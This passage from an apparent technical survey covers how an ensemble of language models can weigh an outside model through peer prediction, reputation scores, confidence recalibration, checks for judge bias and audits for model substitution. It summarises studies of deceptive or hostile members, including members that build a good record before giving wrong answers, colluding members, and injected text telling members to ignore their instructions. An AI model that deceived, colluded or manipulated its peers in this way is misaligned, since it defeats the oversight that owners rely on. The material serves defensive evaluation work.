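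Suppose the expert thinks there is a 50% chance that another member will say "yes". It raises this estimate to 70% if the newcomer says "yes" and lowers it to 30% if the newcomer says "no". When the newcomer says "yes", it scores ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 if the other member also says "yes" and ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 if the other member says "no". If the expert's estimates are accurate, honest answers score 0.08 on average. An answer with no bearing on the question leaves the estimate at 50% and scores 0. If the newcomer reports the opposite of what it believes and the expert takes the report at face value, the average score is −0.26.

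Qiu and colleagues prove that a member can't raise its expected score by lying when all the others are honest. The proof requires either that everyone starts from the same beliefs or that the pool of members and experts is large and varied. It also assumes that members try to maximise their scores, which most commercial models have never been trained to do. For a group with a newcomer, it is more useful to know whether the scores track quality even when these conditions don't hold.

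Experiments suggest that peer prediction can distinguish more reliable models from less reliable ones. With a small Mistral model as the expert, larger versions of Llama 3.1 received higher average scores than smaller ones on questions from 85 subject areas, and the scores correlated positively with accuracy. In another test, the researchers told some copies of a model to deceive and others to be honest. Peer prediction separated the two groups even when the copies were more than 100 times the size of the expert. A judge model that rated each answer did worse than guessing when the deceptive copies were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction needs probabilities only from the expert, which can be a small open-weight model, so it works even when the owner has only black-box access to the newcomer.

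These tests compared models within one developer's family, so they don't show whether the scores would be fair to a newcomer that phrases its answers differently. The scores are also relative, so they can suggest that one model is better than another, but not that it is right on 85% of clauses.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion is an unsolved problem. Shared errors could have much the same effect without any intent. Three models that always give the same answer predict one another perfectly, even when that answer is wrong. The newcomer that corrects them predicts their answers less well and could receive a lower score, as it did under the Dawid-Skene method.

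### Reputation scores

Once a newcomer has joined, the group can keep a running record of how it performs. A common way to turn that record into a reputation score comes from the Beta Reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002:

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The added numbers give a newcomer with no record a score of 0.5 and stop it from reaching 1 after a single success.

| Record | Score |
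|---|---|
| No trials | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 4 successes | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 20 successes | 21/22 = 0.95 |
| 20 successes, then 1 failure | 21/23 = 0.91 |
| 20 successes, then 20 failures | 21/42 = 0.50 |

After 20 successes, one harmful failure lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.91, and it takes 20 failures in a row to return it to 0.5. The formula also treats every failure alike, so missing an unlimited-liability clause lowers the score no more than misreading a trivial one. A hostile member can exploit both weaknesses by answering easy questions honestly until it has a high score.

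One possible remedy is to lower the score faster after a failure than it rises after a success. This makes the score less accurate. Armstrong analysed a running average that moves part of the way towards 1 after each success and towards 0 after each failure. If a member's true accuracy is *θ*, and the average moves at a rate *u* after successes and *d* after failures, its long-run expected value is

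*θu* / ( *θu* + (1 − *θ*)*d* )

A member's score settles at its true accuracy only if successes and failures count equally. If failures count four times as much, a member that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. An owner who fears hostile members may accept that distortion, but should not use 0.69 as an accuracy in the voting formulas.

The owner must also decide what counts as a success. On a marketplace, buyers can rate each seller after a sale, but an ensemble produces one combined answer. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the owner can't tell from that answer how much each member contributed.

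Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, used a judge model to fill this gap. The judge gives the group's answer a reward between −1 and 1 and estimates each member's contribution to it. Each member starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5, which is then updated by the rule

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

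For example, if the learning rate were 0.2 (an invented figure), a member that contributed 0.5 to a completely wrong answer would have its score reduced from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. A model called the coordinator receives the scores when it writes the group's next answer.

The main experiments used groups of five small models, three of which were instructed to introduce subtle errors. Showing the coordinator the credibility scores usually improved its answers. For groups of Qwen models that exchanged messages at random, it raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. A plain majority vote did even better on that benchmark, although most members were hostile. This was possible because the hostile members sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which made them a weaker threat than a determined attacker would be.

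The results also depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as judge, accuracy on the same mathematics questions fell by 54%. They concede that if a group needs a judge this capable, it may be simpler to have the judge do the task itself. A judge could also be biased for or against a newcomer's answers, and that bias would carry over into the newcomer's credibility score.

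### Checking the current answer as well as the record

A reputation score cannot prevent the first harmful answer from a member that has behaved well until then, so MiniRep adjusts each member's reputation according to its current answer before counting the votes. It estimates the answer's quality from its agreement with the other answers and from a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that checks whether the answer is correct. Another small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tells the other members to ignore their instructions. A suspicious answer loses weight immediately, and the member that gave it has less influence on later tasks.

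MiniRep also caps the combined weight of members that run on the same underlying model, which it calls a clone group. Without this cap, someone who added ten copies of one model would gain ten votes. The cap would also help in the earlier example, because the three identical models would no longer count as three independent judgments against the newcomer.

Zhang and colleagues use a geometry problem to show the danger of relying on reputation alone. Three hostile members with high reputations give the centre of a circle as (3, 1), while seven honest members correctly answer (3, −1). Whether the three win depends on how the group weights votes by reputation. If the weights are the reputation scores themselves, three members rated 0.95 outvote the seven only if the seven are rated below 0.41 on average. If the weights are the log-odds of those scores, the three win if the seven are each rated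 below about 0.78. Log-odds weights are optimal when members are honest and independent, but a rule that makes good use of reliable members also gives more influence to an attacker with a false record.

The experiments used groups of ten members, up to three of them hostile, and 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. The researchers tested every combination of four mixes of strong and weak models, four ways of choosing the hostile members and seven attacks, which gave 112 attack conditions for each benchmark. In some attacks, the hostile members all gave the same wrong answer. In others, they built up a good reputation first or made a small change to an otherwise honest answer.

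| Average score (%) | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Emotion labels, all correct | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep did best on mathematics, where it beat all seven rival methods in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. The simple Beta score was the best rival under attack. MiniRep's lead was about 7.5 points both with and without an attack, so most of it may come from choosing answers better in general. The small model that checks each answer could be responsible, but the researchers compared complete systems and didn't measure the effect of each part separately.

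The other results are mixed. MiniRep led by only 0.23 points on programming under attack, and without an attack it was 1.75 points behind a plain majority vote. It also trailed on emotion labels when partly correct answers earned credit. The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks, so they are not 112 independent tests. The members answered without any discussion, so the experiments did not cover the harm a persuasive member can do in a debate.

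For a group with an outside model, the most important limitation of MiniRep is that someone must specify which members are clones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a registry of members could do this. Their proposal is reasonable if hosts and developers report clones honestly, but the cap would not apply to a cloned newcomer sold under another brand unless the group had its own test for shared ancestry.

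### What a stated 90% means

A group can also ask the newcomer for a confidence figure with each answer. This takes almost no extra effort, but the figures are hard to compare with those from other models.

In an early experiment on adding an outside model to a uniform group, Duan and Wang (2024) set the outsider's weight by hand instead of working out its reliability. Their paper, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Consensus through Third-Party LLM Integration*, describes combining three copies of Meta's Llama 3 with Baidu's ERNIE. The models discussed sums such as 3 + 27 × 3 + 7 over three rounds and then voted. Software calculated each Llama's weight from the probabilities behind its text, so an uncertainty of 0.153, for example, became a weight of 1 / 0.153 = 6.5. ERNIE's weight was 10 in their illustration.

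The group got 94% of 100 problems right, compared with 46% to 73% for other methods. But Duan and Wang took the other figures from another paper and did not report how ERNIE did alone, so the group's score may simply reflect ERNIE's skill at arithmetic. The experiment is an early example of a group with an outside member, but it includes no method for working out how much to trust that member.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated confidence of 11 models averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

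In one of their tests, each model guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. Ten of the 11 models had nearly the same average chance of being right, between 53% and 54.5%, but their average confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3, both from Anthropic, were at the two extremes. A correction worked out for one model may therefore not suit another from the same developer.

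On Nel's questions about future events, models from five developers had accuracies between 64% and 69%. The average gap between their confidence and the actual results ranged from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2. Part of that range may come from GPT-5.2 misunderstanding the prompt, which asked how likely a "yes" outcome was. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, even though its scores imply that most of its answers were "no", so it may have been reporting confidence in its own answer. If so, its calibration was better than the 39.5 suggests, but a group that pooled the models' figures would still have misinterpreted GPT-5.2's.

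A weak newcomer may even sound the most confident. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found that, of six models, the less capable ones overestimated their performance on programming questions, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. Similarly, Armstrong found that among 18 models on BigCodeBench, those with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident one was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. For the nine larger models that ran on cloud services, the figure was 46%, and its difference from 50% could be due to chance.

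### Recalibrating each member

The owner can correct for this by comparing each model's confidence with its results. Armstrong's method divides a model's recent accuracy by its recent average confidence, then multiplies the model's new confidence figures by the result. If a newcomer claims 90% and is right 60% of the time, the factor is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, and its next 90% becomes 60%. If a current model claims 70% and is right 80% of the time, its factor is 1.14, and its next 70% becomes 80%. When the two disagree, the current model's answer now wins instead of the newcomer's.

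The method keeps separate factors for low, medium and high confidence, because a model may be reliable when its stated confidence is 50% and unreliable when it is 95%. If a newcomer has given few answers in one of these bands, the method also uses its results in the other bands to set that band's factor. The calculation needs only answers, stated confidence and later results, so it also works for closed models.

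Recalibration improved the choice of answers on two of Armstrong's three programming benchmarks. The share of problems solved rose from 87.9% to 92.3% on one and from 13.9% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench. The change on HumanEval was too small to distinguish from chance. IFRS Compliance Verification cites another study in which adjusting each model's confidence separately before pooling reduced calibration error by 46%. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) goes further by proposing to weight models by how well they express uncertainty. It reports that the choice of method makes little difference when the members are similar, so the extra work matters most when one member differs clearly from the rest.

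Correcting a model's stated confidence doesn't always help. When Armstrong's method started on BigCodeBench with no earlier results, it was less well calibrated than a rule that ignored stated confidence and used each model's recent accuracy. When the test moved from easier programming problems to BigCodeBench and the earlier results were kept, Armstrong's method was better calibrated than the rule. A department that moves its panel from supplier contracts to leases should therefore expect old corrections to be wrong at first and keep updating them.

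Those updates require results for every member. When Armstrong recorded results only for the model with the highest corrected confidence, calibration error on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 points, because the records of seldom-chosen models went uncorrected. The legal department would create a similar gap if its lawyers checked only the clauses on which the panel disagreed. Instead, they could check a random sample of clauses each month and grade all four models on each one. At 50 clauses a month, they would need four months to reach 200, which gives an error of five points. The estimate would be useful only if the host was still serving the same model at that point.

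## Do models judge outside models fairly?

Many ensembles use one model to judge or merge the others' answers. Examples include the judge model in Microsoft's Council, the chair of Karpathy's LLM Council and the summariser in a mixture of agents. The judge is often related to a model it is judging (Gemini 3 was both the chair and a member of Karpathy's council), while an outside model may be unrelated to any of the judges.

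A judge can treat an outside model unfairly just by making the same mistakes as the existing members. It can also prefer text that resembles its own, or react to a label that says who wrote an answer. These causes need different remedies, because hiding the label, for example, doesn't correct shared mistakes.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues studied a very simple kind of judge, using the leaderboard data in which they had measured shared errors. They treated one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it gives the same one itself, and rejects a right answer whenever it is wrong. A candidate's judged accuracy therefore differs from its true accuracy by

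(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the candidate is right)

In this invented example, the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions:

| | Weaker model from the judge's family | Outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 76 |
| Only the candidate right | 5 | 14 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 12 | 4 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 67% | 80% |

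When two models really differ by 30 points, the judge's scores for them differ by only 13. The judge would give a perfect model a score of only 80%, but would give a copy of itself 100%.

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company on HELM as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An ensemble that relies on such judges could therefore underrate the newcomers most worth adding, which are those better than its current members. Real judges could do better than this test suggests, because a judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer may notice its own mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that behave like them.

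### Family preference or better answers?

In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models set one another questions, answered them and marked the answers, but never their own. On programming tasks, OpenAI's three models gave an average of 79.94 out of 100 to answers from other OpenAI models and 70.94 to those from other developers' models. For DeepSeek's two models, the gap was only 0.85 points and could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have scored higher because their answers were better.

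The same objection applies to much of the evidence that judges prefer their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of this preference was for answers that were better. Harmful preference, where a judge chose its own wrong answer, persisted particularly on questions the judge answered poorly.

A judge that can't solve a question might choose its own wrong answer because it is judging poorly, rather than because it prefers its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing a judge's votes when it evaluates itself with its votes when it evaluates another model. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Poor judging therefore explains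 many individual cases, but probably not most of the effect.

Researchers can separate favouritism from quality by keeping the candidate the same and changing the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open-weight models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders. In the table, support is the share of comparisons that a family won, and a pair counts as a tie if the winner changed with the order.

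| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |

Every family did better with its own judge than with the other judges, by 6.7 points on average. The advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. By that comparison, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased (62% support for Qwen's answers and 46% for the other families'), while the Yi judge looks fair (49.7% for Yi's answers and an average of 50.1% for the other families'). The OpenAI result in *League of LLMs* rests on this kind of comparison, so it is weak evidence of bias.

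Awuni and colleagues also adjusted for human preference on 248 pairs where two annotators had agreed on the better answer, and the family effect did not shrink. This makes hidden differences in quality a less likely explanation, although the annotators had agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, relied more heavily on human ratings. Nine models from four developers answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then acted as judges. The researchers modelled each judge's score roughly as

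judge's leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

Claude and GPT judges gave their own families a bonus, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonus was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had such close scores that even this small bonus could change which of them ranked higher. Because the human ratings were noisy, the measured bonuses may include some real differences in quality. The main results held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from models in other families.

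A study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), found a much larger effect. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than judges from other families ranked the same answers. The judges did not know which model had written each answer. Each family's figure includes the judge's own answer, so the study can't separate a judge's preference for its family from its preference for itself. The evidence is weaker for models that handle images as well as text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that models based on Qwen favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings, but chance alone would produce 9 or more about 7% of the time.

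### Familiar text and the order of answers

One possible reason for family preference is that text from a judge's own family is more predictable to it. A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text based on the text before it. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the judges gave fragments written by their own family about twice the probability they gave fragments written by other families.

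In the statistical model, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of support by about 35% before adjusting for this familiarity (coefficient 0.299) and by about 12% after (0.116). The coefficient fell by 61%, but Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. Something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, and coefficients from this type of statistical model are not strictly comparable. The model families they tested are also fairly old. Still, the result suggests that an outside model that writes unlike the others is at a disadvantage, even if nobody reveals its name.

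The order of the answers had an even larger effect. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% when Gemma was the judge. Random inconsistency can't easily explain rates above 50%, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time will name different winners with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. The judges tended to choose whichever answer came first, so a program that always lists its newest member last could put an outside model at a disadvantage by accident.

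### What a label can do

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and repeated the task 30 times. Because every element came from the same list, a judge could not recognise its own writing style. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

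Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of only 0.003 points.

That figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With them included, the estimate was 0.18. When Chae and colleagues allowed self-preference to vary between judges, the average was not significant even with all ten, but the judges differed considerably. Individual judges can therefore be biased even when the average is near zero. A near-zero average also doesn't contradict the family preference in *Who Judges Matters*, since this experiment removed the familiar text that may cause that preference.

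Chae and colleagues then labeled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model". Judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when it was labeled their own than when it was labeled another model's, depending on the quality being scored. The effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. Six judges both raised scores for selections labeled their own and lowered them for those labeled another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered them.

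In an ensemble, the label "another language model" applies to every member except the judge, so it favors the judge's own answers over all the others more than it singles out a newcomer. The effect also depends on the task. On research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

Models can rate one outside model above another because of its name. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to judge 30 blog posts that the three had written. The label "Claude" tended to raise a post's ratings and the label "Gemini" tended to lower them, whichever model had written it. Gemini chose its own posts as best 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% with correct labels. Claude chose its own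 posts 60% of the time with correct labels, but only 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's.

False labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12. Votes exaggerate the effect because any gain for one model is a loss for another. The experiment shows that names can matter, but with only ten blog titles and three models, it is too small to predict how a judge would treat an unfamiliar developer.

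### Whose answer is it?

Members of a debate also judge one another's answers when they decide whether to change their own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes this as adding weight to each answer a member sees. Suppose a member starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 1 on another member's. If seeing each answer adds 1, the weights become 4 and 2, and the member switches to the other answer a third of the time. If the other answer is unchanged but the label "peer" makes it add 4 instead of 1, the weights become 4 and 5, and the member switches 56% of the time.

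To measure this effect, Choi and colleagues ran debates between copies of one model, showing each copy one other copy's answer. They recorded how often a copy switched its answer when the two disagreed and how often it kept it. Copies are equally good, so without bias the two rates should be about equal. On medical questions, copies of Qwen2.5-32B switched 80% of the time and kept their answer 19.2% of the time. After the researchers removed the labels that said which answer was whose, the copies switched 51.2% of the time and kept their answer 48.8% of the time.

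Across five models and four benchmarks, the labels pushed members towards the other model's answer in 18 of 20 cases, whereas the judges in Chae's experiment marked down work labelled as another model's. An outside model may therefore have too much influence in a debate, which is dangerous if it is hostile. In the Qwen case, anonymising the answers reduced switches from a right answer to a wrong one by 64%, but reduced switches from a wrong answer to a right one by only 15%.

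The main tests used copies of one model with the labels "self" and "peer". Choi and colleagues report similar effects between different models. A mixed ensemble shouldn't aim for its members to switch to a peer's answer as often as they keep their own, because one member may deserve more trust.

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tested how showing real model names affects a system that scores political statements. Three models score each statement from different viewpoints. If they disagree, they see one another's scores, reasons and names, and may revise their scores. A fact-checking model's name is also visible. Hiding names only during revision made almost no difference to how far the models moved towards one another. Hiding all names reduced this movement by 0.030 to 0.087 points in groups of three copies of the same model, but increased it by 0.031 points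 in a group of Gemini, GPT and Claude.

Dietrich suggests that names in different parts of the system have opposite effects and that mixed groups are more robust, but chance explains the results equally well. None of the differences was statistically significant, and two runs of the mixed group with all names visible differed by 0.037, more than the supposed effect of hiding the names. The models also moved towards one another whether or not they saw names, so most of the movement must have had another cause.

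### Comparing the remedies

Hiding names takes almost no effort and prevents a judge from reacting to a label. Karpathy's program already does this before the members rank one another. Hiding names does not remove family preference, as the blind medical rankings show, because the judge can still find the text familiar. A neutral model could first rewrite all the answers in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, though rewriting might introduce errors. Asking the judge to reason at length before its verdict may also help, since *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that this reduced harmful self-preference.

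Using judges from several families limits the effect of any one judge's preference for its own family. If one judge favours its relative by 6.7 points, averaging its scores with those of three unrelated judges reduces the advantage to about 1.7 points. An outside model with no relative on the panel would still be at a small disadvantage. The owner can avoid this by excluding judges from comparisons that involve their own family, or by using a judge from a developer with no model in the ensemble.

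Rankings by several models can be quite accurate. In *League of LLMs*, the programming ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the mathematics ranking had a rank correlation of 0.74 with MATH500. But each ranking covered only eight models, and the judges had reference answers. A panel also can't correct mistakes its judges share. Kohli's nine models, for example, were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

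Another remedy is to have a model from a different family check the judge's reasoning and make the final decision. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested such auditors on questions with misleading hints. One hint was a claim that most people had chosen a particular answer, and another was the user's opinion. The first judge was Qwen2.5-72B.

| Accuracy (%) | Popularity hint, auditor alone | Popularity hint, auditing Qwen | User's opinion, auditor alone | User's opinion, auditing Qwen |
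|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 88.7 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 88.0 | 71.5 |

Without an auditor, Qwen scored 83.0% with the popularity hint and 65.5% with the user's opinion. As auditors, GPT-4o raised the first score and GLM-5 greatly raised the second. Kimi resisted the popularity hint well on its own, but as an auditor it cut Qwen's accuracy by more than half. An owner therefore can't choose an auditor by its family or its own test scores, and a bad choice can be worse than having no auditor.

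When Wang and colleagues chose the auditor by type of misleading hint, using separate test questions, accuracy averaged 88.4% over four types, compared with 80.5% without an auditor. This method requires knowing in advance which type of hint a question contains. The results don't show that the auditor must come from a different family, because the only same-family test began with a much smaller Qwen model. The experiment also didn't test for family preference, so it is only indirect evidence that auditing would make a judge fairer to an outside model.

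Checking the judge against graded answers addresses the problem more directly. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each pair of judge and candidate, since a judge may overrate one model and underrate another. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose using human ratings to estimate the bonuses a judge gives, then subtracting them from later scores.

The legal department doesn't need a judge for yes-or-no clauses, because software can count the votes. If the panel wrote contract summaries, the department's lawyers could grade a sample from every model and compare their grades with the judge's. Suppose the judge gave the outside model 80% when the lawyers gave it 90%, and gave a model related to the judge 67% when the lawyers gave it 60%. The department could then add 10 points to the outside model's average and subtract 7 from the related model's. This would make the overall comparison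 fairer, but it wouldn't show which summaries the judge had misjudged. If the judge also chose which summary the department used each time, a lawyer would still have to check the important ones.

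## Is the outside model the one its host says it is?

The legal department estimated that the fourth model is right on 85% of clauses. That estimate no longer holds if the host secretly swaps the model for another, which is called model substitution. An honest host can also invalidate the estimate by moving to a newer version or changing a setting.

### Why a host might change the model

A host that doesn't run a model as advertised is usually trying to save money. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, it can do so by serving a smaller or older model, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, giving the model less time to reason, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a more innocent explanation, that a host may send some requests to a less busy variant when a model is overloaded.

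Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through one interface. They found undisclosed model substitutions, conversations in which the model lost earlier information, and bills that didn't match the published prices.

Other differences can be legitimate. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and Cai and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who tracked changes in ChatGPT's abilities over time. A host may store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output. The host may also use different sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, or add a hidden system prompt, which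 consists of instructions placed before the user's text.

Whether a change is legitimate depends on what the host has promised. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding services, treats the developer's 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B as permitted and its 4-bit version as a substitute. Lu and colleagues found that three permitted settings moved the model's behaviour further from the default than three altered versions did, so an auditor can't catch substitution just by looking for large differences.

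### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers, which offer closed models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. The study excluded brokers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, which Karpathy's LLM Council uses.

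The team audited three of the resellers in depth, testing eight models at each. It used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a few questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 (45.83%) failed this fingerprint test because the answers best matched some other model's. At one reseller, GPT-4o-mini's answers looked like those of a small open-weight Qwen model.

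False alarms probably don't explain all 11 failures. Lu and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 14.6% of honest services running on default settings. At that rate, three or four of 24 honest services would fail. But the rate could be higher for resellers that add their own system prompts. In two of the 11 cases, the best match was also a larger model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a host trying to save money would have little reason to serve.

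The program may also detect a real difference but name the wrong substitute. It matched two resellers' GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But on competition mathematics the resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service, and a model that small should have scored far lower.

The most worrying result was for Gemini-2.5-flash, which answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. All three had passed the fingerprint test for that model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning cut short or switched off, but they could not check this.

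A fingerprint match with another model is evidence that the reseller served that model, but it doesn't prove this or show that anyone meant to deceive. A pass means only that the test found no evidence of substitution. It doesn't prove that the model is authentic, and the Gemini result shows that it doesn't guarantee normal performance either. In this small sample, a reseller's price relative to the official one did not predict how much accuracy fell.

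### Auditing as a hypothesis test

Cai and colleagues frame the problem in statistical terms. For any prompt *x*, the promised model has some probability of giving each possible reply *y*, written P_spec(*y* | *x*). The service the customer actually reaches has its own probabilities, P_actual(*y* | *x*). The auditor starts from the assumption that the host is honest:

P_actual(*y* | *x*) = P_spec(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* that users might send

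A host has substituted a model if the one it serves behaves differently on some prompts from the one it promised. The auditor sees only a sample of replies, so it has to decide whether the promised model would be too unlikely to produce that sample. A good audit rarely flags an honest host, rarely misses a dishonest one, needs few requests and still works when the host tries to evade it.

A host that substitutes a cheaper model can hide the substitution by sending that model only a random share of requests, or by recognising benchmark questions and sending those to the model it advertises. It can also stop reporting token probabilities, which are the most sensitive evidence of one.

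Simple checks did badly in Cai and colleagues' tests. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name usually failed once a system prompt told it to claim to be Llama. A statistical comparison of two sets of replies lost nearly all its power when only a fifth of the replies came from a quantised version. Exact comparison also failed because hosts' hardware and software differ. Even with randomness switched off, the same model never gave identical text through different hosts across 100 prompts.

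An honest host that uses a different temperature or adds a system prompt also violates the equation, so an audit of real hosts has to compare their replies with those expected under a range of honest settings.

### Counting the replies that don't fit

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes how to check whether a host is running the open-weight model it claims to run. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the host, collects one reply to each, and analyses the replies with its own copy of the claimed model.

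The first step is to score how surprising each reply is. A token's surprisal is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the claimed model gave it. At each point in the text, the model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect and its variance. The standardised score of a reply is

*z* = (total surprisal − total expected surprisal) / √(total variance)

In an invented example, the claimed model picks a common word with 90% probability or a rare one with 10% probability at each of 30 tokens. A typical reply contains three rare words and scores 0. A reply with eight rare words scores (8 − 3) / √(30 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.04, which is very unusual for this model.

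The second step allows for the host's settings. If an honest host uses a higher temperature, all its replies contain more rare words and their scores rise. The auditor therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. If the rare word has a 20% chance at that temperature, six rare words are normal, and the reply with eight rare words scores only 0.9. A substitute's replies are more likely to stay surprising at any temperature, particularly when they make up a small part of the batch.

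In the third step, the auditor counts the replies that still score above 3. Finally, it compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, it generates replies with its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest settings, including different temperatures, a default system prompt and penalties for repeating words. For each setting, it finds a count that at least 95% of simulated honest audits do not exceed. It uses the highest of these counts as the threshold to avoid flagging an honest host whose setting naturally produces odd replies.

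For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the audit's threshold was seven out of 200 replies standing out. If a host secretly uses a substitute model for a tenth of its replies, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, and roughly eight of those have to stand out for the audit to flag the host.

The researchers tested the method on real replies from 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate for any host was 3.5% on short replies and 0.2% on longer ones for Qwen, and 0.3% on short replies and 6.9% on longer ones for Gemma. They then mixed real replies from substitutes with replies from the claimed model. The table shows how often the audit, using 200 requests, flagged a mixture in which 10% of the replies came from a substitute.

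| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
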